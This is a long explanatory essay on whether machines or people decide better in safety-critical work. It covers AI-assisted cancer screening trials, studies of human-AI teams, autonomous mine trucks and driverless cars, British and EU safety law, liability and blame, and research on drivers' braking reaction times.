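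A machine's failure to flag a problem can mislead people too. In a smaller experiment, ten British readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but with the AI they found only 39%. A supervisor may likewise treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that all is well, and the same worry arises from studies of over-trust among mine drivers.

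Both experiments exaggerate the likely harm, because the researchers included far more machine errors than a screening clinic would see and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez reports another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether the researchers attributed it to a machine or to a human expert. A second person who checks the first person's work may therefore be misled by its errors unless the two work separately.

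The direct evidence on lost skill comes from four Polish centres where doctors use colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, to look for growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, 19 experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without the AI. Sánchez warns that a difference in the patients or the season could explain the fall, since the comparison was not randomised.

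If the fall is real, doctors' detection rate drops by six percentage points whenever the AI is off. Two randomised trials found that the same kind of AI raised detection by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was on. Even using the smaller benefit, patients as a group still gain unless the AI is off for more than 60% of examinations. Losing a little skill may therefore be acceptable in a clinic where the AI is nearly always available. It is harder to justify in a chemical plant or a mine, where the machine tends to hand over control in the most dangerous cases.

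### Do people and machines do better together?

If supervision worked as intended, a person working with a machine would outperform either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people, AI and the two together on the same task, and the experiments provided 370 comparisons in total.

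Combinations of people and machines did better than people alone, with a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores on a test typically varied by ten points, the combination would score about six points more than people alone and about two points less than the better performer.

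When people chose from a fixed set of options, combining them with AI produced worse results than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (*g* = 0.19), although with only 34 comparisons this gain could have been chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most operational decisions are choices from a fixed set, such as whether to brake or which site to inspect, so the first result is the relevant one for workplace safety.

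The effect of combining people with AI also depended on which performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One study in the collection shows both patterns with the same experimental design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
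| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds, so someone who always knew which to believe could reach those figures. The participants came close on the birds but fell far short on the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, supervision works best on the tasks where people least need the machine. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

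The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but fell short of the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone. This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and warn that these associations may reflect other differences between the experiments.

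Sánchez describes a medical trial that fits the overall pattern. Fifty doctors worked through difficult cases, some with GPT-4, an older language model, and some without it. The median score was 76% for doctors with the model, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for the model alone.

These results should concern anyone who relies on a human supervisor, but they don't show that firms should remove the supervisor. The researchers identified whether the person or the AI performed better after seeing both scores, while a mine has to choose in advance and may not know which is better. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so other ways of sharing the work got little testing. An average over hundreds of ordinary cases is also weak evidence about the unusual case in which a supervisor might prevent a disaster. Such cases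 support keeping people in charge only if supervisors do intervene successfully in them, and the evidence on vigilance and lost practice gives reason to doubt that.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A large Swedish trial shows that radiologists and software can work well together when the organisers divide the labour carefully. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which took place in a screening programme where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the unmarked images first. This arrangement cut the number of readings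 by 44% in the first 80,033 examinations.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. About 106,000 women took part. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, which is the share of women without cancer who got a correct all-clear.

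The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This 12% reduction could easily have been due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the other benefits, and the results ruled out an increase above 18%.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI group therefore had about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer afterwards. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have been found years later or would never have harmed the woman. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how much the earlier detection helped.

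The trial settles some questions because a computer assigned every examination to a group at random after the images had been taken. The two groups should therefore be similar in age, family history and everything else that affects cancer, including things that nobody measured. Any difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from the way the radiologists read the images. As with Joyce and her two treatments, nobody can know what the other method would have found in a particular woman, but randomisation makes it possible to estimate the average difference across thousands of women.

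Comparing hospitals, or one hospital before and after it buys the software, can't isolate the effect of AI, because a hospital that adopts AI early may also have newer scanners or keener radiologists. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined five non-randomised studies and found 22% more cancers detected with AI. Three randomised or paired trials gave a combined figure of 13%, with a margin of error wide enough to include no benefit. Ciurescu and colleagues say that hidden differences of this kind would produce such a pattern. The evidence for that explanation is thin, though, because the Swedish randomised trial alone found 29% more cancers, which is above the 22% from the non-randomised studies.

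Comparing a mine's injuries before and after automation has the same weakness, because the company may also have rebuilt the roads and kept people away from the trucks when it automated. It could get better evidence by randomly choosing which shifts or routes use the autonomous trucks, if it could do so safely. Even then it would need very many shifts, since serious injuries are rare.

The trial is consistent with the finding that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people do better with AI than without it, and the trial compared only radiologists who used the software with radiologists who didn't. Because no group had the software read the images alone, we don't know whether it would have done just as well without the radiologists or missed cancers that they caught.

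### Person, machine or both

A fair comparison therefore needs to test the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Without testing the two together, an organisation can't tell whether a supervisor adds anything. If it leaves out the machine alone, as the Swedish trial did, it may credit the combination with results the machine would have achieved by itself.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), another study of breast screening, came close to having all three. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any reader saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

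| Who read the mammogram first | Cancers found | Women recalled who had no cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 |
| AI alone | 246 | 615 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,295 |

One radiologist with AI found the most cancers of the three methods. This may be because either the radiologist or the AI could send a case to the discussion, so nobody had to decide whether to trust the machine. But the combination found only 15 more cancers than the AI alone and recalled 680 more healthy women, or about 45 for each additional cancer. Whether it is the better method depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a needless recall.

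Even the AI in the middle row had human help, since radiologists discussed every case it flagged. Dembrower and colleagues think this probably made the AI look worse than it was, because the radiologists in the discussion knew when two colleagues had already seen nothing wrong.

The Stockholm design didn't need random groups, because every reader judged every image. Researchers could compare people and machines in the same way on slower judgements, for example by asking an inspector and a program to rank the same list of sites. But each woman's care followed from all three readings, so researchers can't tell how many interval cancers there would have been if only the AI had read the images. They would need separate groups to find out. The method also can't work for braking, because once the machine has stopped a truck, nobody can observe what the driver would have done.

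The result of such a comparison also depends on when the person is measured. Suppose, with an invented figure, that doctors using AI find growths in 35% of colonoscopies. That is 6.6 points above the Polish doctors' rate before the AI arrived (28.4%), but 12.6 points above the same doctors' rate three months later (22.4%). The apparent benefit nearly doubles because the doctors' rate fell, with no improvement in the machine.

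The doctors' earlier performance is the right baseline for deciding whether to introduce the machine, and their later performance is the right one for planning what happens if it breaks down. To find out whether its autonomous trucks decide better than practised drivers, a mine has to record how those drivers perform before the trucks arrive, because ten years later the only people left to test may be controllers who have hardly driven since.

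## The case that beating a human is the wrong standard

A mine that has carefully recorded how its drivers perform still has to decide whether beating them is good enough. Suppose investigators could prove that an average driver in the Jimblebar truck would also have hit the water cart. A sign at the intersection would still have cost almost nothing and might have prevented the collision, whoever was driving the truck. People who reject the human benchmark think a machine's owners should answer for failing to take reasonable precautions, even if a person would have done worse than the machine.

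### How low the human bar is

National crash rates include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) points out that a vehicle that only matches the average driver is therefore "somewhere between drunk and sober". To estimate how much better ordinary people can drive, Goodall used a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans over 30 million miles. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up an estimated 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. Drivers as a whole had 20.2 crashes per million miles, about 1.5 times the rate of 13.5 for those driving well.

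Nearly all of the difference came from attention, since drivers were distracted in about half of the sampled clips. The study counted minor bumps as crashes, so good driving might reduce deaths by a different amount, and alcohol probably matters more in fatal crashes. Drivers with a child in the back seat did even better, crashing half as often as the sober, rested, attentive and cautious ones, although they may also have chosen safer roads and times of day.

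A driverless car could be safer than one with an average human driver and still be much more dangerous for its passengers than a bus. In Goodall's figures for the United States between 2008 and 2017, 0.28 car occupants died per 100 million person-miles, compared with 0.015 bus occupants. A driverless taxi with half the car's death rate would still be about nine times as deadly for its passengers as a bus with a human driver. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues on similar grounds that cities should invest in public transport. But buses also kill twice as many people outside the vehicle per mile as cars do in Goodall's figures, perhaps partly because they run on crowded city streets.

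A mine also has alternatives to autonomous trucks, such as moving some of its rock by conveyor belt or keeping its drivers and fitting their trucks with automatic braking. An autonomous truck that is much safer than an unaided driver might not be safer than a driver with automatic braking and a fatigue alarm, and its manufacturer has no reason to suggest that comparison.

### What a lower average can hide

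Thieme and colleagues summarise a 2022 workshop in Dublin where 30 specialists discussed the goal of making autonomous systems "as safe as current systems". One practical objection was that driverless vehicles had not covered enough miles for a fair comparison. Comparing their behaviour with a model driver instead, as the UN's lane-keeping regulation does, requires somebody to define how people drive. The shortage of miles is now less serious for driverless taxis, but it remains a problem for most workplace machines.

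Their objection about unfamiliar hazards has held up better. A machine can lose its radio connection, hackers can feed it false signals, and two components that each work properly can interact dangerously. None of these has a close human equivalent, so a comparison with past human accidents may miss them. In June 2022 more than half a dozen driverless taxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours until employees moved them. Human drivers rarely all stall together. That September another driverless taxi stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. Nobody was hurt in either case, but a stopped taxi could block an ambulance, so stopping isn't always safe, even though it usually counts as the safe response to a fault.

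Invented figures can illustrate Thieme and colleagues' point that everyday accidents might fall while the potential for catastrophe rises. People operating a chemical plant cause ten accidents in a decade, each of which kills one person. The control system that replaces them causes only three such accidents, but there is a one in ten chance per decade that a hidden fault in it will cause an explosion that kills 20. Expected deaths per decade fall from ten to five, with three from the small accidents and two from the explosion (a tenth of 20). But in nine decades out of ten there will be no explosion, and the plant's record will show only three deaths, which understates the risk.

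Anyone who counts every death equally should still choose the control system. The two options would be equally bad only if its owner treated each death in the explosion as 3.5 times as bad as a death in a small accident. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. It thinks employers should allow for this, but it doesn't give a multiplier.

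The weakness of this objection is that people could raise it against any new technology, since nobody can rule out a disaster that has never happened. People also cause catastrophes. The objection is most convincing when its supporters can explain how the disaster would happen, for example through a faulty software update that reaches every truck on the same night.

Thieme and colleagues add that developers who settle for matching people miss the chance to build a much safer machine and may fail to win over the public, which tends to tolerate fewer accidents from machines than from people.

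### Three standards for one fleet

British employers already have a duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and it doesn't depend on outperforming anyone. In the leading case on what this means, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a miner's widow sued over her husband's death. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a legal advice charity, explains that the law required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of its underground roads secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable.

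The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that an owner must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE adds that a firm can't refuse a precaution because it can't afford it. HSE also says the disproportion must be greater when the risk is greater, but it has no formula for how much greater.

A hypothetical mine shows how this duty differs from a human benchmark. Its drivers injure 12 people per million truck hours, and careful drivers would injure eight. A manufacturer offers an autonomous truck that would injure nine. Radio beacons on all the other vehicles would help the truck detect them sooner, reducing injuries to five. The fleet will run for a million hours over its life, the beacons cost £3 million, and the mine values preventing one injury at £500,000.

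| Standard | Truck without beacons (9 injuries) | Truck with beacons (5 injuries) |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing drivers (12 injuries) | Passes | Passes |
| At least as good as careful and competent drivers (8 injuries) | Fails | Passes |
| Risk as low as is reasonably practicable (no fixed number) | Probably fails | Passes if no other affordable precaution remains |

The beacons would prevent four injuries, which the mine values at £2 million, but would cost 1.5 times that. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject them, but the mine would probably have to buy them because 1.5 is hardly a gross disproportion. It could refuse to build separate roads for all other vehicles if these cost £60 million and prevented only three more injuries, since the cost would be 40 times the benefit.

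The duty can also work in favour of machines. HSE warns that new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable, and that even a universal practice in an industry may not be good enough. If autonomous trucks with beacons injure five people and cost little more to run, a mine operator whose human-driven trucks injure 12 may have to justify keeping the drivers. People who think machines already make better decisions could accept this standard and use it against employers who are slow to automate.

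The drawback of this standard is that it is vague. Reasonable people could disagree about what an injury is worth or where gross disproportion begins, and a company that does its own calculation may be tempted to choose figures that suit it. A target based on human performance is easier to state, but it is less precise than it sounds because, as discussed earlier, human performance is hard to measure.

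### The rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, sets a demanding human benchmark. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim both to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to improve road safety overall. The Department for Transport published a draft on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), lawyers who reviewed the draft in June, noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under a 2018 law.

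The Act allows a standard higher than that of a careful and competent driver, but the Department for Transport proposes to keep to that minimum. It argues that this is already above the average driver, who is sometimes careless or impaired. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard unambitious for a machine. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could save lives.

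It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to test one, and collision figures are available only after the government must decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles for how a vehicle should behave, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within its operating domain. This makes approval practical, but it assumes that a vehicle that behaves well in tests will also crash less often.

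The standard depends on who counts as a careful and competent driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a much higher standard than an ordinary licence requires. The British draft says that any human data should come from comparable places and from drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and following the traffic rules.

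In the European Union, machinery must meet health and safety requirements before it is sold. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers software and autonomous systems. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines, such as a vision system that detects workers, from the EU's AI Act into this regulation. The moved requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). They must reflect the AI Act's rules on keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. This could eventually give researchers better records of what workplace machines do.

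Manufacturers have asked for more time to meet rules on cybersecurity, one of the hazards that the Dublin workshop raised. CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) urged the European Commission to postpone those provisions to December 2027, partly to give smaller firms time to recruit or train experts.

### A reasonable person or a reasonable machine?

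When an injured person sues for negligence, a court normally compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done. If a self-driving truck caused the injury, the defendant is the company that made or operated it, and lawyers disagree about whether to compare the truck's decision with that of a reasonable driver or that of a reasonably well-designed machine.

Comparing an automated truck with a human driver is simple and protects victims from technical excuses. If the truck runs into a parked vehicle that any driver would have seen, its maker can't avoid liability by explaining that sensors work differently from eyes, or that the fleet has an excellent average. But the comparison can be too lenient. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to start braking and the truck's hardware could do it in 0.3, but poor software makes the truck take 1.5 seconds as well. At 40 km/h,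 the truck travels about 13 metres further than it needed to, yet a court that compared it only with a driver would find nothing wrong.

A court that used a reasonable machine as its benchmark would notice the wasted 13 metres. It would also have to hear from engineers about what other designs could do, which costs money and favours the richer side. When a technology is new, there may be no comparable machine, and if every manufacturer makes the same mistake, the mistake may look reasonable. The choice of benchmark matters less where the law makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, though even then courts may ask whether a safer design was feasible.

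The law professor Ryan Abbott took the idea further in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He proposed that if a machine is safer than a person, its supplier should face ordinary negligence claims instead of the stricter liability that usually applies to products, so that the law doesn't discourage safer technology. Under his proposal, once machines are reliably safer and practical to use, courts would judge people by what a machine would have done. A driver could then be negligent even after reacting as fast as any human can. That seems unfair to the driver, but it seems less unfair to apply the same standard to an employer who could have bought the machine and chose not to.

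### Who bears the new risk

Standards based on total harm leave out who suffers it. Goodall imagines an automated vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians, and thinks it may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. One objection is that pedestrians as a group become less safe so that people in cars can become safer. It isn't enough to object that some people die who would otherwise have lived, because that is true of almost any safety measure, including a new traffic light. Under the British draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which still seems to permit a small increase.

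HSE is more willing to add up gains and losses when the hazard stays the same. If a fan protects workers by blowing fumes towards the public, the employer subtracts the public's added risk from the workers' benefit. If a precaution creates a different hazard, such as falling while putting up a screen to catch dropped tools, the employer must control that hazard separately, and must give up the precaution if the new risk, once controlled, is greater than the one it removes. On this approach, a mine could offset collisions that injure technicians against collisions that no longer injure drivers, but it would need separate precautions against falls from the masts of a new radio network.

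Consent is harder to fit into such a calculation. A haul truck driver accepts the risks of driving in return for a wage. When the trucks become autonomous, a water cart driver has to share the road with them and may get nothing in return. Asking the water cart driver to agree doesn't solve the problem if refusing means losing the job. But nobody asked that driver to consent to sharing the road with tired colleagues in 200-tonne trucks either. The lack of consent is a good reason to consult workers, explain how the machines behave and let people refuse dangerous work, but a weak reason to keep a more dangerous system.

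In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes two writers who draw opposite lessons from drug trials. One, a neurosurgeon, argues that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical, and that driverless cars have reached this point. The other, who co-wrote a book on driverless vehicles, argues that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. Commenters on Schneier's post answered that deaths alone don't stop a trial, because the question is whether more people die with the treatment than without it. They are right about the statistics, but patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and independent monitors can end it. A pedestrian in a city with driverless taxis has no such protection unless a regulator provides it.

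A death also raises the question of who must answer for it. Under Britain's scheme, a regulated company remains responsible for each authorised vehicle. Thieme and colleagues suggest a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, so that investigators can trace the fault. These arrangements can lead to compensation and a better design, but they may not satisfy a family that wants to know who decided to take the risk, unless the company can name the people who approved the machine and say what they knew.

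### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that juries may not assign responsibility consistently. The World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* describes a study in which researchers showed 164 people several workplace accidents involving a person and a robot. Participants usually blamed the person if they were told that the person was operating the robot, but usually blamed the robot if they were told that it was autonomous and the person was only monitoring it.

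In experiments on cars that a person and a computer control together, however, participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake if the other did not. When both made mistakes, they blamed the computer less than the person. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public, and perhaps the courts, would tend to excuse manufacturers in such cases, and that regulators might need to set safety rules themselves.

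Participants in these studies judged brief descriptions, whereas a real jury would hear days of evidence. The results still give a company reason to think carefully about how it describes a supervisor's job. People may overlook a fault in the machine if the company says the supervisor shares control. If it says the supervisor only watches, they may blame the robot, which can't pay compensation or learn from a trial, and overlook the managers who chose it.

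### How safe people want machines to be

In several surveys about how safe driverless cars must be, most people wanted them to be much safer than the average driver. Goodall reviews one in which researchers asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, about acceptable death rates. Half of those asked about human drivers accepted 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about driverless cars accepted only 0.028, which is 86% lower. The researchers had told participants that American roads were about four times as safe as they really are, which may have made the answers stricter.

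In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked about half of their 1,745 American participants how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be, in terms of accidents avoided, before they would ride in it. They asked the others the same question about a human driver for a ride service. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than average. At 75% and 90% safer, people were significantly more willing to ride with a human than with an equally safe machine.

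Participants also rated their own driving, and the median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who thought most highly of their own driving demanded the safest cars. The scale didn't let anyone choose a rating below average, so Shariff and colleagues ran a second survey using percentile ranks, and again found that confident drivers demanded safer cars. In a third study, they tried to correct people's inflated views of their own driving, but the demand for extreme safety proved hard to change.

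These findings help predict who will buy or ride in a driverless car. They are weaker evidence about what the law should require, since part of the demand for safer machines rests on a mistake about how well people drive. But wanting more safety from a machine that takes away one's control isn't obviously a mistake. Passengers who want more safety can call another taxi, but few mine workers can choose which trucks they share the road with, so a regulator has more reason to set a high standard for them.

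### The cost of waiting

A high standard can lead to more deaths if it keeps a better machine out of use. The best-known version of this argument is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Groves compared 500 possible futures for American roads, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average driver, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, the government waits until 2040 for cars that are nearly perfect. These spread faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

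Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined. It also saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths from assumptions the user supplies, including how quickly people adopt automated cars, how quickly those cars improve, whether older ones can receive the improvements, and how much safer ordinary cars become.

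The most important assumption is that putting cars on the road makes them improve faster. The initial 10% advantage saves few lives by itself. If such cars did 5% of the driving in a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. The difference of 520,000 lives arises because the early cars become nearly perfect five years before the late ones go on sale, and have already begun to replace human drivers. If engineers could make the same progress with small fleets and simulations, or if permission to sell a mediocre car reduced the pressure to improve it, waiting would lead to fewer additional deaths.

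Waymo's history supports part of the assumption. Its cars needed millions of miles on public roads, but they reached a crash rate far below that of human drivers without anyone first selling the public a car that was only 10% safer. Careful expansion may therefore provide much of the learning. Kalra expected the right answer to lie somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, partly because a public backlash after an early crash could stop the industry. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of a driverless vehicle company at the time, and says that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

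The argument refutes the demand for near-perfection, but few people who reject the human benchmark make that demand. The hypothetical mine could introduce its trucks as soon as it had fitted the radio beacons, without waiting for a truck that never hurts anyone. Waiting does serious harm only when a precaution takes years to develop. Whoever applies HSE's test can count the injuries during those years as part of the present risk, but has to remember to include them.

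### Where the three views disagree about facts

No amount of accident data can show whether saving 1,000 passengers justifies the deaths of 100 pedestrians. But people who want more automation, people who want humans in charge and people who reject the human benchmark also make different factual assumptions, which evidence could change.

Supporters of machines and supporters of human control disagree about what people would have done in the machine's place. The first group expects a tired driver to brake late or not at all, while the second expects drivers to make many rescues that nobody records. The answer matters even if the standard is what a mine could reasonably have done, because the mine could have kept its drivers. The two groups also disagree about how often people and machines cause harm in the same conditions. If machines cause much less, supporters of human control have to base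 their case on accountability and rare emergencies. If the rates are close, delaying the switch to machines does little harm.

A lower collision rate would not show whether whole workplaces become safer, or whether a person or a program would have been more likely to notice beforehand that the intersection at Jimblebar had no sign.

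## What people do in emergencies, and how little of it is measured

Some researchers think nobody can yet say fairly whether machines decide better than people, because we know too little about what people do. In *Are autonomous cars really safer than human drivers?*, the psychologist Peter Hancock argues that a crash rate means little unless we also know how often people avoid crashing. Human drivers might have one collision per billion chances to crash, or one per trillion. Nobody counts the collisions drivers avoid, and drivers soon forget them if they notice them at all.

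When people and machines work in the same conditions, their crash rates already reflect the collisions that people avoid, so the missing count of those collisions matters mainly when conditions differ. Suppose human drivers at a quiet mine meet ten dangerous situations per million kilometres and crash in one, while autonomous trucks at a busier mine meet 100 and also crash in one. The crash rates are equal, but the trucks avoided a crash in 99% of their dangerous situations and the drivers in only 90%.

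The specialists at the workshop Thieme and colleagues summarise had a different doubt. They thought ordinary drivers vary too much to be described as simply as trained operators who follow procedures. More data would only show how widely drivers vary, so a fair human benchmark for driving would have to be a range rather than a single figure.

### Starting the clock

Published figures for how quickly drivers brake when a hazard appears range from under half a second to more than three seconds, even though response time looks like the easiest part of human behaviour to measure. The figures vary largely because researchers have timed responses differently and given drivers different reasons to expect trouble.

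It is hard to surprise people in an experiment. In *Driver's brake-reaction times*, Johansson and Rumar describe stopping 321 drivers on an open highway and telling them that they would hear a signal to brake within the next ten kilometres, so the drivers were expecting it. To estimate how quickly they would have reacted without warning, Johansson and Rumar repeatedly tested five other drivers both ways and used the ratio between their times as a correction factor. If those five had needed 0.6 seconds when warned and 0.9 when surprised (invented figures), a time of 0.8 seconds in the large group would have been corrected to 1.2. The corrected results for all 321 drivers therefore rely on five people for the effect of surprise.

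*A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) describes a disagreement over how quickly drivers brake. In 2000, a much-cited review by Green proposed typical braking times of 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as the brake lights of the car in front, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the driver's path. Another researcher, Summala, objected that surprised drivers can respond within a second if the danger is urgent enough.

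*Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports that drivers took an average of about 1.1 seconds to react to an unexpected object, based on four studies under controlled and open road conditions. According to teaching material from the University of Idaho, an alert driver may react in less than a second, while others need up to 3.5 seconds.

Some of these figures measure different intervals. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (1994), a guide that American road engineers use, measures response time from when the driver recognises the hazard. Many researchers measure it from when the hazard appears. If a driver takes a second to notice a rock on the road and another second to brake, the response time is one second by the first definition and two by the second. If a machine's maker measures its response from when the software has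 classified an object, and compares that with a human figure measured from when the object came into view, the machine will look faster than it is.

Most researchers use simulators or test tracks because they can't ethically create real emergencies. *Driver Reaction Time in Crash Avoidance Research (2000)* describes a check on one simulator. Researchers staged a similar intersection incursion on a test track and found statistically equivalent reaction times. That is reassuring, but other comparisons of simulators with tracks have had mixed results, and people on a test track also know they are in an experiment.

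Repetition is a more serious problem, because a driver can be fully surprised only once. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 1991 experiment in which drivers responded significantly faster in repeated trials than in the first. In a later experiment, drivers crashed much more often in their first emergency than in the seven that followed. An average over all the trials would overstate how well people handle real emergencies at work, because they rarely get repeated practice beforehand.

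### Why no single response time fits every hazard

Markkula and colleagues avoided these problems by studying recordings of 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes in real traffic, involving cars, trucks and buses. The recordings included the vehicle's speed, the direction of the driver's gaze and video of the road. The researchers looked for the moment when each driver began to brake.

The brake lights of the vehicle in front proved a poor starting point for timing drivers' reactions. In 59% of the events analysed for timing, the lights were already on throughout the driver's last look at the road, and in 7% they never came on. In the rest, the driver usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds later.

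Drivers' braking followed looming much more closely. Looming is psychologists' term for the growth of a vehicle's image in the driver's eye as the vehicle gets nearer. Markkula and colleagues measured it by dividing the rate at which the image's angular width grows by that width. For example, a vehicle 2.5 metres wide and 50 metres ahead fills about 0.05 radians of the driver's view. If the gap is closing at ten metres per second, that angle grows by 0.01 radians per second, so the ratio is 0.2 per second. At a steady closing speed, the inverse of the ratio is the time left before a collision, which here is five seconds.

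Most drivers braked soon after looming reached 0.2. Among 122 drivers who could see it build up, 66% braked within the following second, 16% had already braked, and 18% took longer. Another 142 drivers had been looking away and looked back when looming was already above 0.2. All but one of them braked within a second of looking back, and the average was 0.42 seconds.

The average of 0.42 seconds is far below the 1.5 seconds that the 2000 review gave for a surprise, but it counts only the time after the driver looked back at the road. A driver who looked at a phone for two seconds while the danger grew, then braked 0.42 seconds after looking up, took 2.42 seconds in total to respond. Whether to count those two seconds depends on whether the machine is being compared with an attentive driver or an ordinary one. The results also cover only drivers who saw the danger, because Markkula and colleagues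 left out 11 events in which the driver never looked back before the collision or the closest approach, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had last been closed.

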